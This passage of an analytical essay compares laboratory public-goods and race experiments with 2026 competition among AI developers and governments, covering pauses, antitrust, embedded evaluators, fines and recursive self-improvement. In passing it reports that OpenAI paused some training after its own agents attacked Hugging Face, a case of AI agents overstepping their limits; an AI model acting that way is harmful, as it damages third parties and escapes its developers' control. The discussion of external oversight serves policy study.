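Some critics also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, calls the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. Joint work on safety can even hold safety back. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

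The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually, but that may achieve much less. In Gan's example, if one of the three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it falls to 6 percent if all three follow the same rule. Gan counts only the companies' own gains and losses, so the calculation supports the claim that the companies need a common rule to protect themselves, but it does not show that their customers would be better off.

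### A prize for the highest earner

Suppose the experimenter adds a prize of 12 tokens for the highest earner in each round of the earlier four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4. Players who tie split the prize equally.

| Other players who contribute all 20 tokens | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 | Gain from contributing 0 | Same gain without the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
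| 3 | 35 | 56 | 21 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 42 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | 23 | 15 | 12 |

Full cooperation is still worth 12 tokens more to each player than no cooperation (35 compared with 23), because somebody wins the prize either way. But free riding now pays more, most of all when everyone else cooperates. Under indefinite repetition, the δ needed to deter free riding rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

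The prize has an even larger effect on small breaches. A player who keeps one token while everyone else contributes everything gains 0.6 without the prize and 9.6 with it, because she finishes one token ahead of the others and takes the whole prize. A developer that secretly cut a few days of testing might gain in the same way if a narrow lead were enough to win.

Adding players increases the gain from cheating. Two players who cooperate fully each get half of the prize, so a cheat gains only the other half, but in a group of ten she gains nine-tenths. This is one reason competition among many developers could be more dangerous than the laboratory evidence on group size implies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows,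 the industry shifts resources toward speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from each company ignoring the harm to the others. Removing the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if companies first take full account of the harm, removing the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. Each cause makes the other worse, so the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts, since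 Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and chose the strength of the prize to produce a fast race.

### Leaders, laggards and outsiders

Contributions in the linear game add up, so if three of four players contribute, the group still gets three-quarters of the possible benefit. Restraint in AI may not add up this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and assumes that only the leader's technology creates a risk of disaster, so a follower that stops while the leader continues makes nobody safer. Gan instead adds up the risks from all three companies, so an agreement between two of them would still have some value.

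*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries. That total does not show how many could ever reach the frontier. If only a handful can, an agreement needs few members, but each is indispensable.

Those members would also be unequal. A rule that slows everyone by the same amount keeps them in the same order, which suits the leader better than a company or country that hopes to catch up. Amodei's essay mentions slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper *China Daily* responded that a global safety framework without China was not truly global. Players in a laboratory can see that a contribution costs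 everyone the same, but a government that is behind may reasonably suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

Being behind matters more if the result is permanent. Laboratory players can recover from a bad start, but companies and states might not get a second chance, either because a catastrophe ends the competition or because the winner no longer needs the losers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but not after a rival has built a decisive AI system. But a lead may not last if customers can switch to a later model. Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by only 2.5.

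### Hidden effort

In the laboratory, a computer records every contribution, but outsiders cannot easily see how much of a developer's computing power goes to making models more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race encourages secrecy, so the parties may have the worst information during a race, when they most need it.

Fudenberg and Koh show why this matters even if both firms want to stop. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Conditional cooperators would give the same answers, but players in the strategy method are paid according to their answers, and Hassabis and Amodei were not.

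In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, one can stop and expect the other to follow. But if they learn of them after a long delay, a firm that stops may fall behind before its rival reacts, and racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. With better information, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second.

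The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other to stop. If a firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the first increases in detection speed can make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping first. In the repeated public-goods game, by contrast, faster detection always makes the threat to stop contributing more effective. Inspections of AI developers might therefore have to be fast as well as accurate before they help.

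In Gan's model, publishing all capability research immediately would remove the problem, because no company could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some findings private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, whom publication would help.

### Disagreement about the danger

Experimenters tell players the payoffs, but AI developers and governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Some people doubt that there is any danger at all, which goes beyond uncertainty about where a threshold lies. Tom's Hardware reports that President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

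The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows how such beliefs change the game. Suppose two countries can each choose whether to build a very powerful AI system. Winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to each. If both build, they are equally likely to win.

| Believed chance of catastrophe | Both refrain | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
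|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

*Your expected payoff.*

At 5 percent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one-round public-goods game. At 20 percent, a country does better to refrain if its rival refrains and to build if its rival builds, so the task is to give each side confidence in the other. The change comes at:

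chance of catastrophe = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

With these payoffs, that is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 percent.

The example also shows that when two countries disagree about the risk, the more confident one can start a race that the other would have avoided. A country that puts the risk at 5 percent will build whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 20 percent, and knows the first country will build, will build too, because building gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. Persuading the confident country of the danger would do more to prevent the race than any promise from its rival.

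The table values refraining at zero, but a leader who expects AI to cure diseases or extend lives would count delay as a loss. That leader would find building worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe were higher than 10 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that people overestimate what they would gain from racing and overlook how much it encourages their opponents to race.

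*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race no matter how large the disaster would be, provided it would hit all of them. This makes sense if a player cannot make the disaster less likely by holding back. It is less convincing if one side's restraint leads the other to stop, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple version of such a race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

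A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), and players who tied got 50 each. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent for a player who chose it every time.

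| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

*Observed choices are averages from round two onward.*

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when two Unsafe players could expect to earn far less than two Safe ones. One reason may be that a small departure from safe play could win the whole prize, as in the four-player example. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would finish half a step ahead. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, her chance of a setback would be under 7 percent, and her expected earnings would be about 103 units instead of 59.

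The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Participants did not choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent condition later, after seeing that people had not behaved as their model predicted. Participants chose Unsafe more often in that condition, but 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

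In one of the main regressions from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Conditional cooperators in the public-goods game respond similarly to others' contributions. The link was weaker in a different analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, and after a player's own Safe choice it was only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

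The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and 0.113). The estimates pointed the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are only associations, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

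In this experiment, choosing Safe pays off only by reducing the player's own risk of a setback. A setback costs her opponent nothing, so choosing Safe is not a contribution to a public good. Before any setback, a player who switches from Unsafe to Safe gives up 1.4 units in that round and her opponent gains only 0.4, so the pair loses a unit. The choice resembles the harmful version of the game that Abbink and colleagues studied, in which each contribution made the group poorer. The design follows an earlier theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), which Han co-wrote and which also assumes that the risk is personal. In the argument for slowing AI, by contrast, one developer's mistake could harm everyone.

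The experiment also does not show how much of the unsafe behavior came from competition, because every participant had a rival and a prize to win. A condition with neither would have shown how often people choose Unsafe simply because it pays more per round. Each game had only two players, who could not talk, make agreements or inspect each other's work.

Few other experiments study repeated races with human players. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2002 experiment by Zizzo in which participants competed for a patent. They also review tournament experiments, in which people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. Those results make it plausible that developers who are behind would take more risks, but the participants were not endangering anyone else. The climate experiments did include a disaster that hit the whole group, but they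 offered no reward for finishing ahead.

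## Which laboratory findings plausibly carry over to AI firms and states?

A laboratory finding carries over to AI companies and governments only if the mechanism that produced it also operates among them. Nobody has run these experiments on the companies or governments, so we can only infer whether a finding carries over from its mechanism and from how they have behaved. Most of the evidence about their behavior comes from 2026, and much of it consists of promises. Delaying a training run is much better evidence of what a company will give up than a statement in favor of slowing down, because the company could lose its lead by delaying but risks little by making the statement.

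### Do companies match each other's restraint?

Conditional cooperators contribute more when they expect others to. Some of them seem to care about fairness, but a company could behave the same way for purely commercial reasons. If its customers would move to a faster rival, it would lose revenue by slowing down alone, but not if its rivals slowed down too.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July described the same competitive pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination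 to pace automated research* points out. Signing therefore did not commit them to slow down if others did. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good and signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

| Month in 2026 | Step | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | None |
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow development | None |
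| August | OpenAI pauses some training after its agents attack Hugging Face | Delays to its own models |
| September | Leaders of four AI companies endorse slower development | None |
| September | Companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | None until they act on it |
| October | Anthropic gives outside evaluators employee-like access | Some secrecy and staff time |
| November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | Some secrecy and staff time |
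| November | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | At least six weeks |

The events of September look most like conditional cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay two and a half hours after it appeared and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

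OpenAI's match was incomplete. In November it signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than what Altman had promised. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months on an agreed set of questions, whereas Amodei had proposed ongoing access. Similarly, most conditional cooperators in Zurich gave somewhat less than the other members of their group. But this is a single case, and OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so later ones may go further.

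Amodei's proposals also suggest that Anthropic would do more if its rivals had to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A conditional cooperator might well act this way, but so might a selfish company that wanted the law mainly to slow its rivals.

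The clearest sacrifice is Anthropic's decision to delay the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

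A six-week delay matters more for a company's position in the race than for its overall speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If that pace continued but the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, scores would still grow about 1.7 times as fast over a year as they did before October 2025. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September.

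All of this conduct has possible commercial explanations. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the suspicion that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing. This is a weaker explanation for the delay, which Amodei announced after the listing, although a listed company still has investors to impress. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy it. Better protection reduces the risk of misuse but also guards some of the company's most valuable property.

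Amodei describes a commercial reason for restraint, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If a practice attracts enough staff or customers to cover its costs, it resembles a game with an MPCR above 1, and rivals will adopt it without having to trust each other. But they will stop when further restraint no longer benefits them commercially, probably well before they would accept a delay that gives a competitor the lead.

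The most likely inference is that companies' restraint depends partly on what they expect rivals to do, just as participants' contributions in the laboratory depend partly on what they expect from others. Events in 2026 don't show whether fairness or strategy motivates that restraint. OpenAI's pause in training, described by Holland & Knight, is weak evidence for either motive because it followed an attack by the company's own agents.

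There is even less evidence for governments. Amodei writes that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto. Governments may also be conditional cooperators, but neither response offered any restraint for the other side to match.

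### Can rivals talk freely enough to make promises?

Talking raised cooperation in the laboratory mainly because it let players agree on a plan and promise to follow it. Company executives can do this as well as student players can, and they know whom they are dealing with. American antitrust law is the main obstacle to such agreements.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that only restrict output, as illegal in themselves. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court might class a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, and Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument could then make it legal. A court would view joint funding of safety research very differently if each company still set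 its own timetable.

Antitrust law therefore leaves the most room for shared research, which companies may already have reasons to publish, and the least for a joint slowdown, where each company most needs to know what the others will do. A federal law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Holland & Knight considers government involvement important, and possibly a new legal exemption as well. Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules.

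Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is clearly right about some measures, since a company can admit evaluators or postpone its own training run without an agreement with a competitor. But the case for communication is strongest for measures that would put a company at too great a disadvantage if it acted alone.

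Without private negotiations, executives can only make public announcements, which resemble the numbers players typed at Brown. Those numbers made no difference on average, and the executives' September statements were even less precise. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so Musk and Amodei may have endorsed quite different things.

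The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is easier to negotiate because it is a single number. A government could ask each company how long it would agree to wait and apply the shortest wait to all of them, much like the common minimum in Munich. The laboratory results on communication most plausibly carry over to companies in talks of this kind. This is an inference, and it depends on every serious competitor taking part, since two outsiders were enough to ruin most agreements in the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues.

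No antitrust law prevents governments from talking to each other. In September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Incident reports may prevent misunderstandings, but neither step limits what either country builds. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of self-improvement harder still.

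Starting with the easy agreements could help the two sides learn to trust each other, as experienced teams did in Ohio. But a country gives up little by forgoing uses it never wanted, so keeping such a promise would be little evidence that it would accept a limit on the pace of AI development. Talks between governments could plausibly raise cooperation if they led to specific promises about pace, which the steps announced in September did not include.

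### What can embedded evaluators reveal?

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside an AI company much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, could show outsiders more of what the company does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses unreleased models and whether its safeguards cover all of them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the attack is a good example of what tests before release would miss.

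Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

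An earlier METR study, separate from the embedded team, gives some idea of what such access can uncover. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees. It estimated how fast the models were improving and concluded that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

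Rivals and regulators could hardly have learned this from released models. METR was evidently free to publish unwelcome findings, since its conclusions were awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress. The findings do not show that Anthropic broke a promise, because most of the acceleration METR measured came before the September essay, and in that essay Amodei committed the company to admitting evaluators but not to any particular speed.

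Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Evidence that an AI company is keeping an agreement may also help its rivals catch up. Players in public-goods experiments don't face this conflict, because learning that someone contributed 12 tokens doesn't help them overtake that person.

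Even the conclusions may be too imprecise for some agreements. Suppose companies agreed that their benchmark scores should grow no more than twice as fast as before October 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could tell whether the company had kept to the limit. The interval is also far too wide to detect the effect of a six-week delay.

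Specific acts are easier to verify than speed. An evaluator with access to the records could check when a training run began, or whether researchers used a new model during a waiting period. Agreements about such acts would probably be less prone to the kind of errors that made fines wasteful in the Sydney and Bonn experiments. They would also allow a faster response. METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's July 15 models 16 weeks after that date, which is slow when rivals are only a few months apart. An embedded team could report a breach sooner if its contract allowed it.

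An evaluator's usefulness depends on the terms it works under. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion.

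Embedded evaluators might therefore give rival American companies better information about one another, though far less exact than what players had in the experiments. They would reveal nothing about a company that refused to admit them or about a secret government project. For a similar arrangement between the US and China, each country would have to let the other, or inspectors both trusted, into its most sensitive laboratories, and neither has agreed to that.

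### Who would punish a company or a state?

Formal sanctions worked in the laboratory because the software imposed a large enough fine every time. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but the accord has no legal force and no equivalent system of fines. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presents its agreements with assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord.

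Players in Munich also kept a good part of their non-binding commitments. Similar compliance among AI companies might not be enough if the least careful company determines the danger. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

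Laws come closer to the formal sanctions in Copenhagen, because a company cannot escape them by declining to sign. Some US state laws provide for audits, and the EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. If skipping a precaution were worth $1 billion to it, the fine alone would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Fines would still give the company a reason to take cheaper precautions, and a public penalty could also drive away customers.

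Amodei wants American law to go further. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block training or release under defined conditions. Blocking a training run removes the gain from cheating, so nobody has to calculate how large a fine would deter it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, although Democrats, who would control both houses of Congress from January, had called for a bill.

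Courts can also make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a company should remain liable even if it has complied with AI legislation. Liability makes a company give some weight to harm to others, but it works poorly for the largest disasters, since no company can pay more than it is worth. Formal enforcement therefore plausibly carries over to companies within one country if inspectors can detect violations and the penalties exceed the gains from violating the rules.

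Peer punishment probably carries over much less well. A company could criticize a reckless rival, recruit its staff or stop sharing research with it. The rival would usually know who was responsible and could retaliate, as players did when Nikiforakis let them punish their punishers. Companies that tried to share the burden by organizing a boycott could face antitrust claims.

No higher authority can fine a state. The US could punish China by denying it computing power, and Amodei already wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end its remote access to data centers. American suppliers would lose sales, and China could retaliate by restricting exports that American companies need. Unlike laboratory fines aimed at free riders, these restrictions would apply however China behaved, so they would give it no reason to cooperate.

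To reward restraint, the US would have to offer to lift some export controls if China accepted a limit that inspectors could verify. But lifting them would shrink the lead that Amodei wants the controls to protect. China would also find it hard to punish the US, because trade restrictions would hurt Chinese companies and invite retaliation. Other governments could close their markets to an offender, but each would bear its own losses while everyone shared the benefit. So the laboratory finding that cheap, well-aimed fines sustain cooperation probably does not carry over to rivalry between great powers.

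### A small group, perhaps near its last round

The small number of leading developers seems favorable to cooperation. Alberto argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and Berkowitz counts four major laboratories. In the experiments, pairs and other very small groups often sustained high contributions when the return was high. The companies also compete again with each new model, so they have a future relationship to protect.

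Unlike a laboratory group, the group of frontier AI developers can grow. A company that slows down gives others time to reach the frontier, and each newcomer must then join any agreement on restraint or undermine it. Entry is made cheaper by open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Restraint by the leaders may therefore enlarge the group that has to cooperate. If so, results from fixed groups overstate how stable an agreement between today's leaders would be.

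A last round could be an even greater problem. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but the study covers one company, and McCandlish points out that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues. Even a mistaken belief that a decisive win is near could weaken cooperation. Trump's remark that the winner of AI wins suggests that some governments think a win would be decisive.

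Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using its latest model to build the next one for 60 to 90 days. This would give researchers time to study the new model, and it could also give rivals longer to notice a breach before the company's advantage grows. METR's study took about 77 days, so the wait would allow roughly one such study. The benefit to rivals is an inference from the models of repeated play, and it disappears if the company can hide when it finished training.

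Governments have a longer future together than companies do. The US and China will go on trading and competing over other matters even if one gains a large lead in AI, so each can threaten to withdraw cooperation elsewhere. In this respect, the results on indefinite repetition carry over more plausibly to governments than to companies, unless one side expects an advantage so large that the other's threats no longer matter.

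### Results that probably depend on the laboratory

Several features that experimenters built into the game to isolate one motive or mechanism are missing from competition over AI.

| Laboratory feature | What it made easier | Competition over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers stay anonymous | Fining free riders without fear of revenge | Targets usually know who imposed a sanction |
| Players have equal endowments and payoffs | Agreeing on a fair contribution | The same delay costs the leader and a laggard different amounts |
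| Records are exact | Aiming fines and threats at the right player | Outsiders rely on estimates and redacted reports |
| Some players misunderstand the payoffs | High contributions in the first round | Companies can pay advisers to find the profitable choice |

Equality matters because it gives players an obvious standard for how much each should contribute. An equal delay favors whichever AI company is ahead, so a company that is behind could reasonably ask for a shorter one. The leader could reply that unequal delays would reward companies that had spent less on safety. Players in Munich often failed to settle this kind of dispute. The high contributions of equal groups are therefore a poor guide to what unequal rivals would agree on without help from a government or a common rule.

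Subjects' confusion about payoffs is the feature of the experiments most likely to have inflated contributions, and well-advised companies are unlikely to be confused in the same way. The finding that people start by contributing about half their endowment is therefore not a reason to expect AI companies to give up half of what they could gain by racing.

Companies can still misjudge their own interests, but their mistakes won't necessarily look like generosity. Unlike a selfish player in the linear game, who does best by contributing nothing, an AI company has selfish reasons to take some precautions, because an accident could ruin it. If it underestimates that danger, it will take fewer precautions than even a selfish but well-informed company would.
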